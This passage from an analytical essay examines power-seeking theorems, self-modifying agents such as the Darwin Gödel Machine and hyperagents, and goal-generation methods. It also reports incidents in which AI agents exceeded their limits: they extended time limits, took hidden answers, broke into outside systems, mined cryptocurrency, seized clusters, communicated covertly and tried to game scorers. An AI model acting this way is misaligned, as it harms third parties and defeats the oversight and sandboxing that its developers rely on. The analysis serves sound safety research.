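All these cases start from a known goal. A separate body of work asks what agents would do under most goals, and its best-known result comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

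R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect starting from s. The average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control which state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the quantity bounded as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent stays forever, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With n permanent destinations, each one step away, POWER is n/(n + 1). Ten destinations give 0.91, a hundred give 0.990 and two hundred give 0.995. Each added option therefore raises even this measure by less than the one before,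 and Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the average reward of the best state.

The theorem counts permutations of a reward function, which keep the same list of rewards but change which states get them. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Left leads to shutdown, and right leads to a choice between two permanent states, a and b. The agent receives 3 for shutdown, 1 for a and 0 for b, so it goes left. There are six ways to assign these three rewards to the three states. In four of them, a or b gets the 3, so an agent that cares about the long run goes right.

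Turner and colleagues prove that if the states on one side of a fork include a relabelled copy of those on the other, at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger side as favour the smaller. One version of the result holds at any discount factor but requires strict symmetry in the environment. Another applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, and its conditions are easier to meet. In Pac-Man, for instance, death leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

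The proofs do not cover gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1. They also describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour under most reward functions. Their method of counting gives every permutation of a reward function equal weight, though the paper acknowledges that designers may be much more likely to specify some than others.

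### Permutations that are not on the list

We can apply these ideas to an agent that draws goals from a goal space by treating each goal as a reward function that equals 1 in the states where the agent has achieved it. POWER then averages over the goals that the generator can draw, so it measures how well placed the agent is to achieve whichever goal comes next. An arm that must choose where to wait before it learns its next target has a reason to wait near the middle of the box. Waiting there is power-seeking in the technical sense, and it requires no new resources.

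Turner and colleagues do not discuss fixed lists of goals, so this example is an inference from their definitions. An agent must choose irreversibly between a table, where a block can rest in any of 225 positions, and a data centre, whose machines can be in any of 1,000 configurations. If every state is a possible goal, 1,000 of the 1,225 goals require choosing the data centre. But if the agent's list contains only the 225 block positions, every goal on it requires choosing the table.

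The theorem applies to the first count but not to the second. Permuting the reward for "block at position 17" can produce a reward for "machines in configuration 640", which the arm's generator never draws. The argument would extend to the second count only if the list were closed under the swap, meaning that for each listed goal that favours the table, the list also contained its swapped counterpart in the data centre. A fixed list need not meet this condition, so the theorem may imply nothing about resources that none of the goals needs.

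If the agent could visit the data centre and return with better control of the block, the listed goals would give it a reason to go. That reason would come from the detour calculation, with its limits on delay and remaining gain. Counting permutations would not strengthen it.

### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent resources explicitly in a universe made up of separate regions. In each region, the agent can take actions that use up or produce resources, and having more resources makes more actions available. The agent maximises the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action that gives the agent back all the resources it used, plus some extra. For example, solar panels can generate more energy than it took to make them.

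They prove that if an agent doesn't care what happens in a region and can get more resources out of it than it uses there, without disturbing its best plan, at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. If those resources would also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts them. If the agent does care about the region, and the best and worst states there differ in utility by Δu, every optimal strategy still extracts resources when the gain elsewhere is greater than Δu.

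Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their argument with the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. The agent can burn any 0 or 1, which permanently ruins that bit and yields one unit of energy. Flipping a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. They show that the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about.

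The result holds only if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the neglected region has bits, a condition that matters a great deal for bounded goals. Suppose the agent values one row of eight bits, three of which are 0, and is indifferent to another row of eight. It can burn three bits in the second row and use the energy to complete the first. Burning the remaining five would gain it nothing. Under the first theorem it may still burn them, since doing so doesn't set back its goals, but under the second it no longer has to. Once its goals are complete, the agent has no reason either to take more resources or to stop taking them.

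A ceiling on reward also makes the third theorem's conclusion easier to avoid. If extra resources could raise an agent's success by at most 0.1, a concern of 0.1 for the region where people live is enough to remove the guarantee that the agent will strip that region of resources. With unbounded utility, a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh any fixed concern. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) lists bounded utility and risk aversion among the familiar ways to make such trades less attractive. He adds that designers choose how much weight each region gets. If they gave the human region a high weight, under the same theorems the agent would move resources into it.

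Bounding the utility does not by itself remove the reason to gather resources. If the agent is indifferent to a region, Δu is zero there, so any gain is enough to justify gathering them. The model also has no discounting and no reward for finishing early, which puts it in the last row of the detour table. It is of little use for studying self-improvement because the agent is not part of its environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing computing power by letting an agent with the right resources act more often than once every hundred turns, but they call such devices ad hoc.

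### Random desires and real costs

Gallow tests the general claim by assuming as little as possible about what an agent wants. He independently assigns a random desirability to each way the world could turn out, then asks which choices become more likely. In a one-off decision between any two options, the agent is equally likely to choose either. He finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later, but none towards resources or self-improvement. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, since an agent can't easily predict what its improved self will choose. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the usual case for the bias towards keeping present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

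Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, a distinction missing from Bostrom's thesis. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would keep its owner waiting if it stopped to gather resources. In the detour example, this agent would have a high p and a steep discount.

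The even odds apply to one-off decisions and to complete plans, but resources are useful mainly for what they let an agent choose to do later. In Gallow's own example, an agent sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires are random, it takes the first only one time in ten. So most agents start by waiting, even though no complete plan is more common than another. Similarly, most agents could start by gathering resources if that kept more choices open.

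But an agent may risk its survival to keep its choices open. Gallow imagines an agent that can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and that faces the same choice each time it survives. If its desires are chosen at random, it is more likely to prefer playing, because playing can lead to more possible futures.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) judges the thesis more favourably. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If it extends the range in every direction, as money, energy or computing power might, every agent with any preferences at all will choose it. Tarsney concedes that treating real resources this way is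 a considerable idealisation. His utilities all lie between 0 and 1, so a ceiling on reward does not block the result.

He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might choose between two positions with the same ten possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with equal probability. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with nine outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, over the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

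An agent close to saturation resembles the first of these. It already achieves its goals nearly every time, so it benefits most from protection against the few ways it could still fail and gains little from being able to reach a wider range of outcomes.

Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would have serious downsides. To apply his framework, suppose an agent expects a utility of u if it does nothing, 1 if it seizes absolute power, and 0 if it tries and fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 1 − u. An agent that expects 0.5 would try if that chance were below 50%, while one that expects 0.99 would try only if it were below 1%.

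### Some resources or unlimited resources

None of these results shows that agents would seek resources without limit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that separate support is needed for the claims that resources would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue them, and that those agents would do so far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example of money, which is useful to him and which he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank to get it. He thinks the theorems and informal arguments have not established the third claim.

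He raises two objections specifically to the work of Turner and colleagues. In the first, designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there, so designers could keep agents harmless just by adding states to it. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

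The second objection is that an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would rob her if the values he places on those two acts were swapped, but that doesn't show he could easily have turned out that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. If an agent has a fixed list of goals, reading the list and asking what each goal requires can settle part of this dispute, though it is harder to check what the agent learns from training on the list.

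The detour example suggests a limit on the resources such an agent would seek. Suppose its chance of success is p and each unit of a resource reduces its reward by at least c, through delay, effort or risk. All the units together can raise that chance by no more than 1 − p, so the agent will never seek more than (1 − p)/c of them. If each processor reduces its reward by at least 0.001, the limit is 100 processors at a success rate of 0.90 and 10 at 0.99.

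The bound disappears if the cost per unit can fall towards zero, as it might for an agent that builds machines that build more machines. Some people expect a superintelligence to acquire resources at little cost. Gallow objects that this already assumes something about its desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. The objection is fair when the desires are unknown, but with a competence reward, designers set much of the cost themselves, through the discount factor, the time limit and any penalty for the means used. But c includes only what reduces the agent's own reward. If taking a thousand processors from a hospital is quicker than buying ten, the harm to the hospital doesn't add to c unless the goal-achievement function includes it.

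## Do agents with fixed tasks seek computing power or rewrite themselves?

The robot arm could not obtain even one extra processor, however cheap or useful, because it can neither observe nor alter its code or the computer it runs on. During training, a separate program adjusts the policy's weights using experience from the arm's movements. But the arm does not choose the adjustments, and a movement earns credit only for what happens later in the same two-second episode. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) would not count this as self-improvement. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, they write that ordinary machine learning tunes parameters within a fixed design, whereas a self-improving system has to inspect and rewrite its own working logic. By that standard, Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s was only an advanced learning system, because feedback changed how it played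 but not how it learned.

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text. The software around the model, which Ren and colleagues call the scaffold, passes some of that text to tools. If one of the tools runs shell commands, the agent can read files, launch programs and contact anything the network allows. The scaffold is itself a set of files that hold prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and if the agent's commands can change those files, the agent can rewrite itself by editing them. The model's weights usually sit on a company's servers, where the agent can query them but not alter them. Such an agent might have a shorter list of goals than the arm and still be able to change far more of itself.

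### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will raise its expected utility. The agent's motive to modify itself is part of its own decision rule. In practice, nobody can prove that a change to a complex AI system will help, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

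Their system starts with an archive containing a single coding agent. The agent consists of a language model whose weights stay frozen, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for editing files. A program called the outer loop manages the archive and runs for 80 rounds. In each round, it picks a parent at random from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children, though every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature. It then receives the proposal as a programming task and edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.

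The outer loop then tests the child. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents resolve problems in existing Python projects, the child first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts 140 more. The loop discards children that do not run or can no longer edit code, and adds the others to the archive with their scores.

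One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and raised the success rate from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent could view or replace only whole files, and its descendants improved by learning to view selected lines and replace short passages. Later agents also improved by making several attempts at a task and using another call to a language model to pick the best one.

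The improvements carried over to another model and another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model into the scaffolds, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, without having practised on it. The self-editing also mattered. Progress slowed early in a comparison run where the original agent made every modification, so better editing skills could not feed back into the process. A run that kept no archive and always built on the latest working version also did worse, because one bad change held back everything after it.

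### Selection without a motive

This is self-modification in pursuit of a fixed set of tasks, but it does not show that any agent had a drive to modify itself, because people told the agents to do it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the project, reproduces the prompt that produced the earlier system's proposals. It asks for one detailed plan to improve the agent's coding ability. The agents could not change that prompt, and they received the resulting plan in the same form as a request to fix someone else's software.

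An agent also gained nothing when its child did well. The language model was frozen, so the scores trained no parameters that could have acquired an incentive. The scores affected only which agents became parents. *Hyperagents* gives the formula for its own, very similar method of choosing parents. The chance of drawing an agent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent has produced. An agent that scores exactly m has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children, 0.25 if it has one and 0.1 if it has four. The children's scores enter the formula only by raising m, which lowers the parent's weight further. If an agent wanted the loop to choose it again, its best plan would be to produce no working children at all.

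The process resembles breeding, in which mating the fastest dogs produces faster dogs whether or not any dog cares how fast its puppies are. Selection can eventually create motives, as evolution created hunger in animals. A long enough line of coding agents might likewise come to include code that seeks improvements without a prompt. We can't tell whether that would happen from eighty rounds in which every parent was instructed to improve itself.

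Selection did favour agents that used more computing power. Making several attempts at a task and comparing them takes more computation than making one. The benchmark score counted only solved tasks, so extra computation within each run's strict time limit did not lower an agent's score. According to the detour calculation, small gains are worth pursuing in this situation. If the score had dropped with each call to the model, selection might have favoured agents that used less computation.

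### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that its benchmark tests coding and editing an agent is also coding, so an agent that does better on the benchmark will probably be better at editing itself. If the benchmark tested poetry, a higher score would not lead to better edits. Zhang and colleagues therefore built hyperagents. Each is a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including its own instructions. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It can also look up earlier results and see how many rounds remain.

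They tested the system in four domains. One was Polyglot, where the success rate on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the second, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the third, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on reward functions for walking forward during the run, and was then tested on writing one to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. They held back the fourth domain, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, to test whether the improvements would carry over.

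The table gives results on test tasks for the second and third domains, which the system worked on together for 100 rounds. Each figure is the median of five runs, except those for the starting agent and the existing solutions.

| System | Predicting paper decisions | Writing robot reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each domain by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
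| Hyperagents with the first meta agent kept throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solutions written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The complete system did significantly better than both of its reduced versions and the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Its lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, so the results support the narrower claim that the system can replace the engineers' adaptation work. Starting scores of zero also make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5.

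To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from these runs, kept the meta agent fixed, and had them produce agents for grading mathematics. Accuracy rose from 0.0 to 0.630 after 50 rounds, while the median with the original meta agent stayed at 0.0. Transferring only the experienced meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedure.

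As part of that procedure, the meta agents wrote programs to track scores across generations and a memory for recording which changes had worked and why, though nobody had specifically asked for these tools. One meta agent detected that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of submissions, and corrected it. The tool-building is a modest example of instrumental convergence, because agents working on robots and conference papers built tools that were also useful for grading mathematics, although all of them had been instructed to modify their code.

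The transferred skills appear to have helped the system improve sooner without raising the score it could eventually reach. When the meta agents could keep changing and had 200 rounds, the system reached 0.640 starting from the transferred hyperagents and 0.610 starting from the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The starting agent for mathematics scored zero because of its answer format, so part of what transferred may have been the habit of reading the results and noticing that every answer had failed.

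### What the hyperagents could not change

The agents could edit their prompts, tools, memory and control logic, but not the tasks, the scoring program, the language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also could not edit the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the tests, and to keep runs comparable. They note that every real system has some parts it cannot change, such as its hardware, and suggest that later work could let agents edit more of the system.

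In a side experiment, they let the system rewrite one of these parts, the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In every run, the system soon came up with versions of a well-known formula that balances high-scoring options against rarely tried ones. Its average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant.

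The fixed number of rounds is the closest the experiments come to testing whether the agents seek computing power. Some meta agents wrote code to plan around this limit, with ambitious changes while many rounds remained and cautious ones near the end. They were rationing rounds because they had no way to get more. Within a round, they could make more calls to the language model, up to a time limit. But *Hyperagents* measures progress by round rather than by computation, so we can't tell from its results how much of the improvement came from using more computation.

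Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", citing the finite benchmarks, fixed task distribution, frozen models and fixed tests. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and they suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible.

The scores levelled off well below 1, so the system stopped improving before it reached the maximum reward on the scale. But the achievable maximum may be lower than 1, because reviewers disagree about papers and no agent could predict every decision correctly. The frozen language model may also limit what better prompts and tools can do. To find out which limit matters, researchers would have to remove one and keep the others, for instance by adding new tasks without changing the model.

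### Reaching for means outside the task

The designers of these systems asked for self-modification and confined it to a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can affect. We can learn more about motive from cases in which an agent used means that nobody asked for. Two early examples date from 2024. Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs machine-learning experiments, once tried to extend an experiment's time limit instead of making the experiment faster. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model described a security exercise whose target had failed to start. The model gained access to the machine hosting the exercise and obtained the hidden answer from there. In both cases the task was small, and the agent could issue commands that affected the limits people had placed on it.

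More capable models have since done this on a larger scale. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. In each one, the model had to retrieve a single piece of secret text, called a flag, from a target machine, so its goal space had one member and success was simple to test. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's first report, in July, the exercises did not prescribe a method.

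The most serious incident involved a chain of instrumental goals. Claude Mythos 5 wanted to publish a malicious software package in a public repository. This required an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free email service, published the package and entered a real company's database. It had sought money as a step towards the flag, and the free service met the same need. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents of goals beyond the assigned task.

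The models often described their surroundings as a simulation, and if they believed that, they had little reason to consider harm to other people. Anthropic doubts that this belief fully explains their behavior. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue.

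### Computing power that the task did not need

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case that fits the theory of instrumental goals less well. It presents ROME, a language-model agent trained for software work. Much of its training used programming tasks that automated tests could check. During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration fault or an outside attacker, but their training records showed that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and had used some of its assigned graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

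This is the only one of these incidents in which an agent diverted computing power to something that earns money, in this case cryptocurrency mining. It happened during reinforcement learning on a limited set of tasks. The developers say the mining was not part of the tasks or needed to complete them. They call it an "instrumental side effect", but cryptocurrency does not help a program pass its tests, and mining took processors away from training.

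The agent may have reproduced something from its training data, carried over a habit from other tasks, or learned to value money for some purpose not shown in the records. The alerts recurred across several runs without a clear pattern, which makes a single accident unlikely but doesn't favour any of these explanations. *Let It Flow* leaves a systematic investigation to future work. The case does show that a narrow task and an automatic test are not enough to confine an agent's use of computing power to that task.

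### Agents that kept going after finding the answer

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 comes closest to an example of agents pursuing more than their assigned task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were each supposed to work in isolation on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. The agents found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, and used it to pool discoveries and computing power that OpenAI had assigned to separate tests. They also reached the internet, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

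Many of the agents had already found what they were looking for. The evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the incident independently. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, then spent days on ways to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI explains that the agents had read the public version of the scoring rules and concluded that a correct flag was not enough. OpenAI's own version did not include the extra check, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

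The agents had a goal they could finish, and probably had finished, but they were unsure whether the judge would agree. Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps checking whether it really has ten clips, behaves similarly. The robot arm is scored at every step. An agent that learns its score only after the work is over can keep gathering resources to remove its doubt, even though one message from the scoring program would be enough.

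According to OpenAI, some agents went further and stopped considering what would help with their own tasks, instead seeking access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote that helping a peer would not benefit its own task but might produce a general method. This behavior resembles the instrumental convergence thesis more closely than anything in the Claude incidents, because the agents valued the access for its broad usefulness.

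It may still have depended on a finite list of tasks. With many different tasks unsolved, general access was worth more to the group than to any one member. That explanation assumes the agents acted as a group with a common interest. OpenAI believes the habit of unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. But the agents also interfered with one another's work, and some refused to take part.

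OpenAI began to shut down the test runs on July 19, after a security alert, so nobody observed how far the agents would have gone or whether they would have stopped seeking access once they had solved the tasks.

### Tasks that have no permitted solution

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The incident therefore centered on tasks where the agents were furthest from the maximum reward.

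The detour calculation explains why. If the permitted methods never work, the direct route is worth nothing, and any other route with some chance of success is worth more, however long it takes. The low ceiling does not prevent this, because the agent still has the whole reward to gain. Suppose instead that an agent earns 0.5 for reporting that a task is impossible and stopping. With a discount factor of 0.99, a workaround that succeeds 90% of the time is worth trying only if it takes at most 58 steps, and a workaround that earns nothing is never worth trying.

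Anthropic trains its models on tasks of the last kind, making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training and included more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how biased a model's reasoning is, the resulting model had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for Mythos 5.

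Models also differ greatly on the same limited task. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only when they had correctly concluded that the situation was not real. The rates may therefore be higher than in ordinary use, but every model had the same goal, so the goal cannot explain the differences between them.

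OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks by a factor of more than 100.

None of these incidents tested competence rewards. Developers set the tasks to measure hacking skill or teach programming, and none of them compared a reward for learning progress or self-chosen goals with any other kind. ROME's training was the closest, because passing an automated test works much like the arm's 0-or-−1 score, but nobody varied the reward to see whether the mining depended on it. Unlike the arm, the agents could act on other computers, and with that ability, a single goal with a yes-or-no test was enough to lead one model to look for money.

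## What changes when the goal space is learned from experience?

Developers wrote the tasks for every agent in those incidents, but an agent can also build its goal space from what it has seen. The list of goals then starts short and grows with practice, so nobody can read it in advance to check what the goals will require. How far the list can grow depends on how the system turns observations into goals, which is a separate question from whether any part of the system has an incentive to make it grow.

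### Turning camera images into goals

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) presented RIG, a system for a robot arm that sees its table only through a camera. A goal is a scene the arm should bring about, such as a puck lying on the left. RIG measures progress by comparing short codes for the images instead of their pixels, because two images can differ in many pixels when the objects have hardly moved.

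To learn the codes, the arm first moves at random while the camera collects images, 100 for a simple reaching task and 10,000 for harder ones. The system then trains two networks on them. The encoder e compresses an image into a code, which is a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. The encoder therefore has to keep whatever varies between images, such as the puck's position. Next, the system fits a bell curve to each number in the codes. Drawing one value from each curve gives a new code, z_g, which becomes the goal for an episode. The decoder can turn z_g into a picture for a person to look at, but the arm has no need of it. At each step the policy earns

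r = −‖e(s) − z_g‖,

which is minus the distance between the code of the current image s and the goal code. The reward cannot exceed 0, its value when the two codes match.

The system can compute this reward for any goal, so it also reuses old experience by pairing a stored movement with a different goal and calculating the reward the movement would have earned. Half of the substitute goals come from the bell curves and half from images recorded later in the same episode. The system periodically retrains the encoder on a mixture of the original images and newer ones, so scenes that the arm first produced during practice can enter the goal space.

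On a real robot arm, RIG learned to reach in about an hour. With two and a half times as much data, it learned to push a puck to an average of 4.5 centimetres from its target, compared with 14.9 centimetres for a method that worked on raw images. In 2025, Lintunen and colleagues still used RIG as their example of a reward for doing well at a task the agent has set itself.

RIG's weakness is that its goals resemble its data. If the door in front of the arm was closed in nearly every image, nearly every goal will show a closed door.

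### Goals that are neither easy nor hopeless

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced Goal GAN, which chooses goals by difficulty. The policy practises a batch of goals, each a target position with some tolerance, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target. The system labels a goal suitable if the policy's success rate on it is between 10% and 90%. A discriminator network learns from these labels to tell suitable goals from the rest, and a generator network learns to turn random numbers into goals that the discriminator classifies as suitable. The next batch combines the generator's output with some older goals to prevent forgetting.

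As the policy improves, the suitable goals move outwards. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, for instance, can practise reaching positions near its start before positions round the bend. Results were much the same with any lower limit on the success rate up to 25% and any upper limit of 75% or more. But once the policy succeeds more than 90% of the time at every feasible goal, no suitable goals are left to generate, which Florensa and colleagues describe as the intended end of the process.

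When success depends on chance, the generator can keep proposing a goal after the agent has stopped learning from it. If a goal depends on a coin toss, for example, the success rate stays at 50% and the goal always counts as suitable. Colas and colleagues recommend using learning progress to choose goals in such cases, since practice does not raise the success rate. They also report that a 2019 variant, which draws goals of every difficulty equally often, was more stable and did better on complex tasks. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of Goal GAN in which a trained network predicts the success rate, so the system can label a goal without counting attempts at it.

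More recent systems, including MAGELLAN (2025) and the proposers described in *CompassPlay* (2026), use similar selection rules with language models. Goal GAN's generator learns to imitate examples with the right label, whereas those proposers have an incentive to find tasks that the solver usually fails.

### Practising what is rare

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, tackled the closed-door problem by giving rare states more weight. Their method, which they presented at a conference in 2020, starts with a model q that estimates how common each state is in the agent's experience. It then resamples that experience, giving each state s the weight

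w(s) = q(s)^α,

where α is a negative number, and trains the next goal model on the result. Suppose the door is closed in 90% of the images and open in 10%. With α = −1, the weights are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, which exactly cancel the difference in frequency, so half of the new goals show an open door. With α = −0.5 the share of open doors rises from 10% to 25%, and if the policy reaches those goals, the next round raises it to about 37%.

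Pong and colleagues tested this on a real door by adding Skew-Fit to RIG. Nobody gave the robot any goals or task rewards during training. RIG alone began to open the door only after five hours of practice. With Skew-Fit, the robot opened it occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half. In a simulated ball-lifting task, the other methods barely improved after the first 100,000 steps. Skew-Fit picked up the ball by chance a few times, then set more goals with the ball in the air, and so practised lifting it.

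They also prove that, under certain conditions, the goal distribution tends towards the uniform distribution over all valid states, in which every valid state is equally likely to be the next goal. The system does not need to know beforehand which states are valid. The proof does need several assumptions:

- The valid states form a fixed set of finite volume.
- The policy has some chance of ending an episode in any of them. Occasional random actions are enough if the agent can get from any state to any other.
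- The states that the policy reaches are at least as varied, measured by entropy, as the goals it receives.
- The model's estimates tend to be higher for states that really are more common, and α is close enough to zero for the quality of those estimates.
- The system collects an unlimited number of states in each round, and small changes in its goals or data cause only small changes in what it reaches and learns.

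Each round then raises the entropy of the goals unless they are already uniformly distributed. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy possible on a fixed set, so the growth is bounded. If the arm can distinguish 225 block positions and starts with a single goal, the entropy of its goals can rise from 0 to at most log 225, about 5.4.

The second assumption makes the theorem weaker than it may sound, because a state counts as reachable even if random movement produces it once in a trillion episodes. At two seconds per episode, that would take the arm 63,000 years, and the theorem doesn't specify how quickly the agent learns. The environment also determines the end point. Giving the arm a network connection would add a huge number of valid states, and the theorem would then describe growth towards a uniform distribution over the larger set.

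### How far a goal can lie from past experience

The limit is tighter, according to Colas and colleagues, for agents that reuse past observations as goals or train a generative model on them. These agents can sample goals only within the convex hull of those they have already encountered. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains all those goals and has no dents, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around nails in a board. In their view, this "drastically limits exploration and the discovery of new behaviors".

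The claim is exactly true of a system that replays stored goals, but such a system uses only a small part of the hull. If a robot arm has seen the block only at the four corners of a table, its hull still contains the whole table. A model that blends codes could propose any position on the table as a goal. It could also propose impossible goals, such as a point inside a wall, midway between positions seen on either side.

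Learned models can also sample goals outside the hull. RIG draws its codes from bell curves, which have no edges. If each code were a single number that followed the fitted curve, about one draw in 50 would fall outside the range of 100 earlier ones, and codes with more numbers would fall outside the hull more often. Goal GAN's generator is trained to produce goals slightly harder than those the policy has mastered, and these can be positions the robot has never visited.

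More importantly, the hull moves, because a policy that aims for the edge of its experience sometimes overshoots, and the system adds the result to its data. Pong and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulated four-room world 11 units wide, with a policy that typically missed its goals by only about 0.06 units, less than a hundredth of the world's width. Goals drawn evenly from past experience stayed mostly near the starting point, but they spread through all four rooms when the system favoured rare states. Small errors are therefore enough to expand the hull if the agent keeps returning to its edge.

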